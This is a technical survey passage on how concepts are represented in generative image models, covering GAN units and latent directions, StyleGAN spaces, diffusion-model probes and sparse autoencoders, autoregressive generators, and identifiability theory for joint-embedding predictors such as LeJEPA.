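In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) investigated whether any single unit in an image generator stood for a kind of object. They studied Progressive GANs, then among the most realistic image generators, trained on photographs of rooms and churches. Each layer of such a generator outputs one map per unit, and each map holds one number for every location in a coarse grid over the picture.

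To test a unit for tables, they enlarged its map to the size of the picture and marked every location where the value exceeded a threshold. A separate segmentation network, which labels each pixel with an object class, marked the tables. The match between the two is the intersection over union:

IoU = (area marked by both) / (area marked by at least one)

with both areas added up over 1,000 generated pictures. One unit in the dining-room model scored 0.34 for tables. If the two marked areas were equally large, they would share about half of their area. The tables that this unit marked differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or table parts, and in one layer of the living-room model, 65 of 512 matched sofas.

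A unit counted as a match if its IoU was above 0.05 and it classified more than 75 per cent of pixels correctly. This was a low bar, so the researchers asked people to describe what each of the 512 units in the living-room layer responded to. About 39 per cent of the units (201) were readable in the sense that at least half of the descriptions of each unit used the same word.

A unit can follow tables closely without helping to produce them, so the next step was an intervention. The researchers set a group of units to zero and let the remaining layers finish the picture, which gives x₋. They then set the same units to the average value they take where the object is present, which gives x₊. The average causal effect is

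E[s(x₊)] − E[s(x₋)]

where s is the amount of the object that the segmentation network finds, relative to its usual amount. An optimisation searched for the units with the largest joint effect, and the researchers kept the top 20 for each object.

Setting 20 units to zero removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared, and windows in bedrooms were just as hard to remove. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator never learned to leave out objects that define a type of room. When they switched on 20 door units at one spot on a wall in a church scene, a door appeared in a size and style that fitted the building. The same change in the sky or on a tree produced no door because later layers suppressed it, though the researchers could not explain how.

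They also identified 20 units that were active in pictures with visible flaws. Disabling them cut the Fréchet inception distance from 43.16 to 27.14. This distance measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones. Disabling 20 random units left the distance at 43.17, which makes it hard to argue that the labels only describe correlations.

However, most of the readable units were several layers away from the declared latent variable, z. In the first of the living-room generator's 14 convolutional layers, one step away from z, only two units matched anything, and both were biased towards the ceiling. Units for objects and their parts were common in layers 4 to 7. From layer 10 onwards, units matched materials, edges and colours. The readable variables were therefore intermediate activations to which nobody had assigned a meaning, as in an autoregressive transformer.

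The test is somewhat biased against the earliest layers, because the first layer's maps have only 4 × 4 locations, too few to outline a sofa, and z has no spatial map.

### Directions in the input noise

People can judge z more directly by changing it and looking at the picture. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, showed eleven assessors what happened to ten pictures as z moved along a given direction. A direction counted as interpretable if it had the same effect on all ten pictures and changed only one easily named thing. The table gives the average share of directions that passed:

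| Directions tested | Digits | Anime faces | Celebrity faces | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Single coordinates of z | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Learned | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

For three of the four generators, a single declared variable was no easier to interpret than a random direction. The exception was BigGAN, the ImageNet generator, which feeds different parts of z directly into different layers. Its first layer therefore cannot undo every rotation of z, which may be why its coordinates have more distinct effects.

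The directions were learned without labels. A second network received the pictures generated before and after a shift in z and predicted the direction and size of the shift. Training adjusted the directions to make this prediction easier, which favours directions with clearly different effects. One direction found in BigGAN removes the background and leaves the main object in place. On celebrity faces, though, the method hardly improved on chance.

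A smaller experiment gives more support to the idea that single coordinates can be interpreted. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs via Correlation Analysis*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2020) took a GAN that generates pictures of clothing and changed its 100 latent coordinates one at a time. A classifier's score for a given garment responded strongly to only a few of them. But a coordinate that strongly affects whether a picture looks like a sandal may affect other things too.

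Directions are easier to find with labels. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) generated 500,000 faces with a Progressive GAN and used a classifier to score each for age, gender, smile, pose and glasses. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and looked for a flat boundary in z that separated the two groups. The boundaries correctly classified 95.6 to 100 per cent of the faces from these groups that were held back from training. On the other 480,000 faces, accuracy ranged from 75.3 per cent for age to 90.3 per cent for pose.

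An edit replaces z with z + αn, where n is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. A moderate α makes a face older or turns the head, but a large α produces a different person.

### StyleGAN's intermediate spaces

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, argue that some entanglement in z is unavoidable. Suppose the training photographs include men and women with short hair but only women with long hair. z is drawn from a bell curve, which has no gap where long-haired men would be. The generator therefore has to bend its mapping from z to pictures to avoid producing them. As a result, gender and hair length cannot both correspond to straight, independent directions in z.

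StyleGAN first passes z, a list of 512 numbers, through an eight-layer mapping network, which outputs another list of 512 numbers, w. These numbers then control the strength of the units in every later layer. Because w doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, the mapping network can undo much of the bending in the relationship between z and the features of the image.

To measure this, the researchers fitted a flat boundary for each of 40 facial attributes and calculated how much uncertainty about the attribute remained once they knew which side of the boundary a point was on. They combined the results into a single score, where 1 means no uncertainty and higher scores mean more. The input space Z of a traditional generator scored 10.78, and StyleGAN's intermediate space W scored 3.79.

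Karras and colleagues put a mapping network in front of the traditional generator and measured how well image attributes could be separated linearly in each latent space, where a lower score is better. The network's output space, W, scored 6.52, but the score for its input space, Z, rose to 170.29. The pictures also became more realistic. A GAN's declared latent variable, here Z, can therefore become much harder to read while the model as a whole improves.

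*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) examined the step after w in the successor model, StyleGAN2. In this step, each layer converts w into style parameters, one for each unit, which together form StyleSpace, or S. The researchers compared the spaces using DCI, whose disentanglement score the previous section used for autoencoders. DCI also measures completeness, which is how far a single variable captures each attribute, and informativeness, which is how well a regression can predict the attributes.

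| Space | Numbers | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

These scores are not comparable with those for dSprites or 3DShapes, because nobody knows the true factors of a face. The scores rely instead on classifiers for attributes such as "smiling".

A narrow layer does not explain why S is the most disentangled space, because W is as wide as Z and S is almost eighteen times as wide as either. S also contains no information beyond what is in w, since a linear map and an offset produce it from w. Each coordinate of S acts on one unit of the generator, whereas a coordinate of w acts on whole layers. Training may still compress the information on the way to W. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) cites a finding that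 the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which activations vary, reaches its minimum at W.

Wu and colleagues then searched for channels (single coordinates of S) that act on one part of the picture. They left out 3,040 channels that affect only the overall colouring. Of the other 6,048, 1,871 (30.9 per cent) consistently affected the same region of a face, such as the hair or the mouth. Separate channels controlled the ear's visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring. In models that generate cars and bedrooms, the proportions of local channels were 15.3 and 7.8 per cent. Most local channels were in middle layers, where Bau and colleagues had found their object units.

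### What a successful edit proves

Editing a face by changing a variable in a GAN is an intervention, so it shows that the variable influences the output. It doesn't always show what the variable represents, although smooth edits of faces made GANs look well understood.

In the Progressive GAN that Shen, Gu and colleagues studied, the directions for age and gender had a dot product of 0.49, so moving a face one unit towards "older" also moved it about half a unit towards "male". The direction for glasses overlapped with those for age (0.38) and gender (0.52), while pose and smile were almost independent of the other attributes. Replacing the age direction n₁ with n₁ − (n₁ · n₂)n₂, where n₂ is the gender direction, removed the overlap and made faces older without changing their gender.

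This correction needs a list of the attributes to protect, and it does not always work. In StyleGAN's W space, moving along the direction for age also added glasses. The age direction was nearly perpendicular to the separate direction for glasses, so there was almost no overlap to subtract.

The overlaps reflect the training data. In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that attributes were correlated in similar ways in the training photographs, in the Progressive GAN's pictures and in its latent directions. To reproduce its data well, a generator has to put glasses on older faces more often, but it does not have to use a single variable for age and glasses. If an edit changes both, the generator may have a shared variable for them, or the search may have found a mixture of two separate ones.

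Wu and colleagues ran into the same problem in S. They found a disentangled single-channel control for 16 of 26 attributes. The other ten attributes appeared to be correlated with something else in the training data, such as high cheekbones with smiling. They also marked one of the 16 controls, the earring channel, as entangled with gender.

Selection also makes the results look better. The researchers started with 40 attributes and removed those that were rare, subjective or neutral, which left the 26. They then examined the 30 top-ranked channels for each attribute by hand. Figures in such papers show the edits that worked. When Voynov and Babenko had assessors judge every learned direction, the assessors rejected about 70 per cent of those for celebrity faces.

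Automatic scoring avoids hand-picking but introduces the classifiers' biases. Wu and colleagues noticed that their lipstick classifier might fail to detect lipstick on a man, because it was trained on photographs in which few men wore any. They therefore measured changes in the classifier's score instead of its yes-or-no output. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a classifier that has confused two attributes cannot reliably show whether the generator has separated them.

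### Editing a real photograph

All these edits start from a z that the researchers sampled themselves. Editing a photograph, or finding out how the generator represents it, first requires finding a code that reproduces it, which is called inversion. Since a plain GAN has no encoder, researchers either adjust a code step by step until the output resembles the photograph or train a separate encoder afterwards.

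When Shen, Gu and colleagues inverted photographs with a Progressive GAN, both inversion methods they tried worked poorly, and the resulting faces tended to look Western even when the person in the photograph was Asian. They attribute this to differences between the training and test photographs. StyleGAN did much better, in a test that allowed each layer its own w (an enlarged space known as W+).

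Wu and colleagues found that reconstructions were most accurate in S, less so in W+ and least accurate in W, but that edited pictures looked most natural in W and least natural in S. An optimiser that can adjust thousands of numbers can match a photograph using a code unlike any the generator was trained on, and the known controls do not work reliably on such codes. *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021) analyses this trade-off and introduces an encoder that keeps its codes close to W.

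*Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021) eases the trade-off by finding a code in W and then slightly retraining the generator to reproduce the photograph from it. This suits photo editing better than interpretability, because the retrained generator is no longer quite the network under study. The trade-off remains in *The Devil is in the Details* (2024), which reports much better reconstruction than earlier methods but only comparable editing.

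### Work since 2021

Most of these results are now of historical interest, since diffusion and flow models (which turn noise into data along a continuous path) have replaced GANs as the leading image generators. Researchers then tried to find such directions in the new models, according to *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators* (2025). *LatentGandr* (2026) still describes directions in GANs as better aligned with meaning than those in diffusion models.

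Researchers still use StyleGAN for specialised studies. *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* (2026) measures how much information the code at each of 16 layers carries about artistic style, colour and lighting, and finds that these factors are clearly separated across layers. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) uses expressions sorted by hand to look for StyleSpace channels that each move a single part of a monkey's face.

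Others now look for controls in diffusion models. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) needed controls that people could name, and many of StyleGAN's directions remain entangled, so it uses a method that automatically finds named sliders in a trained diffusion model. Diffusion models still have some of the same problems, however. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) has to invert a photograph before editing it with a diffusion model, and in *SAEdit* (2025), adding a beard to a picture of a woman turns her into a man.

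## How concepts are represented in image diffusion models

A diffusion model's latent variables are noisy copies of the image. Training does not affect what they contain and shapes only the denoiser, the network that turns noise back into an image. Researchers looking for concepts in these models therefore mostly study the denoiser's activations, just as they would study a language model's activations.

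### One denoising step

The denoiser receives a noisy image xₜ and the step number t, often together with a text prompt, and outputs an estimate e of the noise. Removing this noise gives the model's current guess at the clean picture:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · e) / √aₜ

In the deterministic version of the procedure, the next, slightly cleaner image is

xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · e

Generation starts from pure noise and repeats the denoising step between once and about a thousand times. Early guesses at the final image are blurry because many different pictures are compatible with an image that is almost all noise. The deterministic version of this process can also run backwards, turning a photograph into noise from which the model can rebuild it almost perfectly (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022, *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*). Diffusion models thus largely avoid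 the inversion problem that made real photographs hard to edit with GANs.

### Why the noisy copies have no variable for a smile

Each number in xₜ is the value of one colour at one pixel. The noising formula shrinks that number and adds noise to it, but never mixes it with its neighbours. Because this process has no weights to train, a diffusion model cannot learn to put the information about a smile into a single latent variable, as a variational autoencoder can. The information stays spread over many pixels at every step.

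Editing these variables directly works badly. Kwon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adjusting the starting noise to fit a text description produced distorted pictures or the wrong change. Shifting the predicted noise e has little effect, because the shift enters the formula for xₜ₋₁ twice with opposite signs and nearly cancels out. If aₜ is 0.5 and each step of the noising process adds noise with a variance of 0.001, only about 0.07 per cent of the shift remains in xₜ₋₁. Kwon and colleagues instead shifted e only where it enters x̂₀, which leaves about 71 per cent in the same example. This produced the desired edit, but a shift that worked for one face distorted others.

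Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, found directions in xₜ that edit a picture, but they did so by measuring how changes in xₜ affect the denoiser's activations, and each direction applies around a particular xₜ. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) adds that a diffusion model has a separate latent space for every step, whereas a GAN has one that determines the whole image. It also cites a finding that colours that look similar to people have similar representations in StyleGAN's latent space, but not in those of diffusion models.

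### The compressed code in latent diffusion

Stable Diffusion and many later systems add noise to a compressed code instead of to pixels. According to *Generative modelling in latent space*, engineers first train an autoencoder to compress pictures and reconstruct them realistically, then freeze it and train a diffusion model on the codes. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion's code is a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each. That makes 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432, a 48-fold reduction.

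This is a real bottleneck, but its purpose is to reduce the computation needed to generate an image. The autoencoder can save space by recording that an area contains grass without recording every blade, but it must preserve a dog's eyes accurately. Its training does not reward using a separate number for "dog". The code also keeps the picture's layout, because the second network uses it. *Generative modelling in latent space* notes that the word "latent" has drifted from its statistical meaning here, and that these codes "do not represent any known underlying physical quantity". Autoregressive image generators use compressed codes too, so this bottleneck does not distinguish the two families.

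### Directions in the innermost layer

Early diffusion models used a U-Net as the denoiser. This type of network shrinks the image in stages to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. Kwon and colleagues looked for concepts in the innermost layer, where the grid is coarsest. Many papers call this layer the bottleneck, although shortcut connections carry information around it. In Stable Diffusion, it also holds five times as many numbers as the compressed code (8 × 8 × 1,280 = 81,920), based on the layer sizes in *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023).

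Kwon and colleagues used frozen models that generated images of dogs, churches, bedrooms, faces and faces from works of art. For each edit, they trained a small extra network to change the model's innermost activations. The training used CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and texts in a shared space, to make the change in the picture match a change in text, for example from "face" to "smiling face". It used 1,000 images and took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

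The resulting changes behaved much like the directions in StyleGAN. The average change over 20 faces produced almost the same edit as the change computed for a particular face. Doubling a change strengthened its effect, reversing its sign reversed the effect, and adding two changes produced both edits. The same change also worked at different denoising steps.

A study asked 80 participants to compare this method with one that retrained the whole model. This method received 94.9 per cent of overall preferences for ordinary face edits, but 63.1 per cent for edits outside the training data, such as turning a face into a Pixar character. Participants judged the quality and naturalness of the edits, so the study did not test disentanglement. CLIP's confusions between attributes could also carry over into the directions, as with the classifiers used on GANs.

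*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) obtains edits similar to Kwon and colleagues' without their modified denoising formula, by using larger changes. Kwon and colleagues' edits seldom affected the overall style or surrounding objects, but *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) finds that artists' styles form well-separated clusters in the innermost layer of a latent diffusion model, even in noisy images.

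However, the innermost layer may not be the best place to look for concepts. Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024) compared a U-Net's representations with human judgements of which of three pictures was the odd one out, and found that intermediate layers matched best. *FluxSpace* (2025) argues that edits in the innermost layer and several other spaces are often poorly disentangled. Many newer systems replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which has no equivalent layer.

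### Reading and moving objects

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg tested whether Stable Diffusion, which was trained without depth data, represents the three-dimensional layout of a scene. They generated 1,000 pictures, each in 15 denoising steps, and kept the 617 that were suitable. Two existing vision models labelled the main object and the relative depth of every pixel. The researchers then trained linear probes on Stable Diffusion's activations for 246 pictures and tested them on the other 371.

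The table compares the denoiser with the autoencoder that produces the compressed code. The Dice coefficient measures the overlap between the predicted and labelled objects, and a perfect score is 1. The depth error is a root mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Activations from | Step | Object overlap (Dice) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
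| Denoiser | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Untrained denoiser (best result) | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The comparison at step 5 puts the autoencoder at a disadvantage because it was trained on clean images. By step 15 the noise is gone, and a linear probe still reads depth much better from the denoiser's activations than from the autoencoder's. The autoencoder's activations give only slightly better depth estimates than those of an untrained denoiser. The bottleneck therefore preserves enough information to reconstruct the scene, but the denoiser that follows it makes depth easy to read.

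To test whether the denoiser uses this information, the researchers shifted the object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. They adjusted the activations in the first five steps until the probe predicted the shifted outline, then let generation continue. Over 1,855 interventions, the median overlap between the intended outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 without the intervention. A similar intervention on depth reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. These results show that the activations influence where objects appear. However, other models supplied all the labels, so labeling errors affect every score.

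The probe could outline the main object at the second denoising step, when the decoded picture still looked like noise. Interventions late in denoising could not effectively move the object.

### When a concept becomes fixed

In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) measured how late in generation a model can still add a concept. They began with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", switched partway to "a realistic photo of an old person", and let the process finish. A vision-language model then checked whether the person looked old. They repeated this, switching prompts at different steps, for about 800 concept descriptions and five text-to-image models.

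Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to be added early in the generation process. Age and gender usually became fixed around the middle, and accessories later. In Stable Diffusion XL, adding an accessory worked half the time when 41 per cent of the process remained. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the same success rate required 53 per cent of the process to remain for accessories and 69 per cent for physical traits.

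The two flow models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, generally fixed concepts earlier in generation than the three diffusion models. One of the diffusion models, PixArt-alpha, is a transformer, so the switch from U-Nets to transformers does not by itself explain the difference. The timing also depended on context. In a living room scene, a horse had to be added to the prompt earlier than a cat.

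A simple calculation suggests why large-scale properties become fixed first. Suppose there are only two possible pictures, and they differ in k pixels, which are all +1 in one picture and −1 in the other. After noising, the distribution of images has two separate peaks only if aₜ is greater than 1/(k + 1). The peaks separate at aₜ = 0.5 when k is 1 and at aₜ = 0.01 when k is 99. Since aₜ rises during generation, the model has to commit to one picture earlier when the two differ in many pixels than when they differ only in a small detail.

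*Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* (2026) builds a theory of concepts on such peaks. Its method adds a certain amount of noise to a picture and follows the model's estimate uphill to the nearest peak, which represents the concept. More noise merges neighbouring peaks and gives a more abstract concept. On this account, the noisy copies contain concepts as regions of the whole space rather than as separate variables.

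Sammani and colleagues' test shows when changing the prompt stops having an effect, but not which activations hold the concept. They cite earlier work that addressed the second question by training sparse autoencoders at different steps. That work found that a scene's layout forms early and the composition of objects becomes fixed midway.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image model that needs only one to four steps. They ran the model on 1.5 million prompts and recorded how four of its transformer blocks changed the activations at each point of a 16 × 16 grid, which gave 384 million vectors per block. Each block's dictionary had 5,120 features, and the best version used 160 of them at a time.

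To test the features, the researchers generated two pictures from the same noise with slightly different prompts, such as one for a pig and one for a bunny. While the model was generating the bunny, they replaced some of its features with features from the pig. A good intervention should bring the picture closer to the pig prompt while changing little else. They compared this method with transferring individual neurons and with directly copying the block's changes to the activations.

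The sparse features did best in eight of nine editing categories, each with 20 to 47 examples. The exception was object deletion, where the object sometimes moved elsewhere in the picture instead. Direct copying was also highly effective, and the sparse features produced results closer to those of direct copying as more features were transferred. The main advantage of the sparse features was finer control over how much to change.

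One block mostly affected composition, another added details, and a third controlled colour, texture and style. The innermost block had little effect, unlike the innermost layer in Kwon and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different models and interventions, so they do not contradict each other, but they show that a concept's location in one U-Net may differ from its location in another.

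The features also worked in the original Stable Diffusion XL without retraining, and a separate sparse autoencoder gave usable controls in FLUX, a diffusion transformer. Sammani and colleagues object that such methods often reduce image quality and are not faithful to the original model. More recent papers try to address various weaknesses:

- *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) studies activations across successive denoising steps.
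- Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, look up features in diffusion transformers by comparing a text description with the image patches that activate them. They then test each feature by changing its strength, because a recognisable feature may not control anything.
- *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts circuit tracing from language models to diffusion transformers and follows how features influence one another. Two patterns that it found in one version of FLUX recurred in another, but only their direction recurred in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

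*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders for a practical purpose, to prevent a model from generating chosen concepts.

### Autoregressive image generators

*Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* looks for concepts in generators that predict a picture one scale at a time, from coarse to fine. Its method measures how strongly the words for a concept, such as "The Batman", feed into each position at each scale and layer through attention. It averages this score over many prompts, selects the top 5 per cent of positions, and replaces the prompt there with a neutral one, such as "a person".

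The researchers tested this on 500 prompts with a model called Infinity. They used CLIP to measure how well the pictures matched the target concept and the rest of the prompt:

| Positions changed | Match to concept | Match to background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Lowest-scoring 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Highest-scoring 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

The selected positions clearly matter for the concept. They were also stable for four concepts examined in detail, overlapping by about 90 per cent across random seeds and 84 per cent across prompts. Selections for different concepts overlapped by only 4.4 per cent, close to the 2.6 per cent expected for two random selections of this size.

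The intervention is less precise than the background score suggests. Using it to suppress nudity reduced detections from 211 to 55 on a set of 4,703 prompts, but raised the Fréchet inception distance for ordinary captions from 29.3 to 52.4, which indicates much less realistic pictures. Retraining only the selected parts of the model left 75 detections and kept the distance at 29.9.

About 95 per cent of the targeted concept signal occurred in the first two of Infinity's ten scales, which resembles the early commitment in diffusion models. Researchers have found artistic styles, objects and people in both families of models, and both respond when part of the prompt is replaced during generation. This localization method finds where the words of a prompt influence the picture, but it does not find a direction for the concept, which Kwon and colleagues did, or break activations down into features.

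The study did not run its localization method on a diffusion model. It adapted methods for removing concepts from diffusion models to Infinity, but that compares removal methods within one model and cannot show which family is easier to interpret. The separate studies can't be compared directly either, because their models differ in training data, size and text encoder, and their tests use different scores. The timing may be similar simply because both kinds of model settle the coarse structure of a picture before its details. A language model that writes from left to right does not work in this order, so these results provide little evidence about whether its concepts would be harder to find.

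## Joint-embedding predictors and recovery of the world's state

An image generator has to produce a complete picture, including unpredictable details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. A joint-embedding predictor only has to predict an embedding, so it can leave such details out. Its supporters hope that the embedding will then represent the state of the world: which objects are present, where they are and how they move. In 2026 researchers proved that one such model recovers the true factors, up to a rotation, if the data meet strict conditions.

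### The architecture and the case against pixels

Training uses pairs of related views, x and y, such as the visible and hidden parts of a photograph or two nearby frames of a video. An encoder f turns x into an embedding f(x), and either the same encoder or a second one does this for y. A predictor g then estimates the embedding of y from that of x. With a single encoder, the loss is

‖g(f(x)) − f(y)‖²

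Yann LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictor in 2022. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) explain in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that it does not reconstruct its input because predicting every pixel perfectly wastes capacity, which it can save by leaving out detail.

The same freedom lets the network leave out everything. If the encoder outputs the same numbers for every input, the predictor is always right and the loss is zero, a failure known as collapse. Many models, including I-JEPA, guard against it by computing the target embedding with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which isn't trained directly on the loss. Gögl and Yau point out that although this may work in practice, constant embeddings still minimise the loss.

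Other models control the distribution of the embeddings. LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, pushes the embeddings of the whole dataset towards a standard multidimensional bell curve. Its penalty, SIGReg, projects a batch of embeddings onto random directions and measures how far each projection is from a bell curve, so it penalizes constant embeddings.

### What the basic loss leaves open

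Preventing collapse does not determine what each number in the embedding means. The argument from *Social-JEPA* in the first section takes one line of algebra. If an invertible matrix A multiplies all the embeddings of a network with zero error, the predictor only has to undo A, apply g and then apply A again:

A·g(A⁻¹·A·f(x)) = A·g(f(x)) = A·f(y)

which is exactly the new target. The loss can therefore fix an embedding only up to an invertible linear map, and the real ambiguity may be larger. If the predictor is flexible enough, any invertible function can take the place of A, including one that bends the embedding. The basic loss thus doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read the true factors.

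*Social-JEPA* finds that networks trained separately on different views of the same environment learn embeddings related by an approximately linear map. Training thus seems to produce a narrower range of solutions than the loss allows. But two networks can agree because they distort the true factors in the same way.

### Why LeJEPA recovers Gaussian factors

Klindt and colleagues prove a stronger result for LeJEPA. Let z be the list of N true factors. An unknown process, such as a camera filming a scene, turns z into an observation, and the encoder turns the observation into N numbers, h(z). The function h therefore covers both the scrambling of the factors and the encoder's attempt to undo it. The theorem makes these assumptions about the world:

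- The factors are independent of one another, and so are their changes between the two views.
- The factors have the same distribution in both views.
- A factor's value in the second view depends on its value in the first, plus independent noise.
- Each factor follows a standard bell curve and changes according to z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η, where η is fresh bell-curve noise.

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation of a factor with itself across the two views. LeJEPA in its basic form has no predictor. It minimises

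E[‖h(z′) − h(z)‖²]

subject to the condition that h(z) follows a standard bell curve in N dimensions. Since this gives every coordinate a variance of 1, the loss equals

2N − 2 Σᵢ E[hᵢ(z′) · hᵢ(z)]

Training therefore looks for the coordinates that correlate most strongly between the two views.

Consider what an encoder could compute from a single factor. The factor itself has a correlation of ρ. Its square does worse. Averaging z′² over the noise gives ρ²z² + 1 − ρ², so z′² − 1 is on average ρ²(z² − 1), and the correlation is ρ². A suitable cubic function has a correlation of ρ³, and so on. These functions, called Hermite polynomials, can be combined to build any coordinate of the embedding. If w₁ is the share of the coordinate's variance that comes from linear terms, w₂ the share from quadratic terms and so on, its correlation between views is

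w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ

With ρ = 0.9, a linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.9, while one with a fifth of its variance in quadratic terms has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882. Any nonlinearity lowers the correlation, so all coordinates are linear at the optimum. They must also have a variance of 1 and be uncorrelated with one another, so together they can differ from the true factors only by a rotation or reflection.

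The bell-curve condition would not be enough without the pairs. Turning each point of a two-dimensional bell curve around the centre, by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, twists straight lines into spirals but leaves the distribution unchanged. The pairs rule out this twist because it lowers the correlation between views. They supply information that single pictures lack, so the theorem does not conflict with Locatello and colleagues' impossibility result.

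But the pairs cannot rule out a rotation. The 45-degree mixtures of position and brightness from the section on variational autoencoders would satisfy LeJEPA's objective just as well as the separate factors do, so individual coordinates of the embedding need not correspond to individual factors.

### Why only Gaussian factors have this guarantee

Klindt and colleagues also prove the converse: if the first three assumptions hold and every optimal embedding is linear in the true factors, those factors must follow bell curves. The proof looks at the functions of a factor that change most slowly as the factor drifts. If p is the factor's probability density, these functions satisfy

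φ″ + (log p)′ · φ′ = −λφ

where a smaller λ means slower change. Linear recovery requires the slowest function to be a straight line, φ = az + b. Its second derivative is zero, so a · (log p)′ = −λ(az + b). The slope of log p is then itself a straight line, log p is a parabola, and p is a bell curve. For other distributions the slowest function is curved but always rises or always falls. The factor's values keep their order, with some ranges stretched and others compressed.

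Independent component analysis, a standard method for separating mixed signals, fails on linear mixtures of Gaussian signals because rotating the signals leaves their distribution unchanged. For LeJEPA, however, the Gaussian is the distribution that makes linear recovery possible, though the same symmetry prevents the individual factors from being identified.

Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so the researchers also bound the error. If the loss is δ above its minimum and the embedding's covariance matrix differs from the ideal one by ε, the embedding's average squared distance from some rotation of the true factors is at most D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, D is about 0.11. The researchers checked these proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, taking some standard results as given.

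Another of their theorems shows that a rotation does not affect some kinds of planning. The distance between the current state and a goal stays the same when both rotate together, so a planner whose cost function does not change under rotation finds the same plan in the embedding as it would with the true factors. A cost function that depends on a single factor, such as a limit on one joint's angle, does not meet this condition.

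### Simulated factors and a robot arm

The largest simulations scrambled between 2 and 4,096 Gaussian factors with a nonlinear function and measured R² for a linear regression from the embedding to the true factors. LeJEPA scored above 0.999 at every size up to 2,048 factors, while a regression directly on the scrambled data scored between about 0.72 and 0.78. At 4,096 factors, LeJEPA's score fell to 0.66, but raising the batch size from 256 to 1,024 restored it to 0.9994. Klindt and colleagues gave the encoder an architecture that matched the inverse of the scrambling function, so these runs tested the objective more than the encoder's ability to learn. A general-purpose network still reached 0.99 with eight factors.

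In these simulations, a low training loss was a good sign that the model had recovered the factors. Locatello and colleagues found no dependable relation between the two across their 12,600 variational autoencoders. If the data satisfy the theorem's assumptions, someone who doesn't know the true factors can therefore use a low training loss as evidence that the model has recovered them.

When the embedding had only four dimensions to represent eight true factors, R² was 0.49. The encoder kept a four-dimensional part of the factor space almost intact and dropped the rest. The width of the embedding determined how much of the state the encoder kept, but narrowing it did not align the remaining coordinates with single factors.

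A more realistic test used pictures of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the researchers drew the joint angles from bell curves, R² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.9 and above. They then used pairs of frames from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy controlled the arm. The true angles never explained more than 50 per cent of the variation in the embedding, but a linear probe predicting the angles from the embedding scored 0.80 for the shoulder and 0.78 for the wrist when the frames were eight steps apart. Much of the information about the angles was therefore still readable, although the embedding was far from a rotated copy of them.

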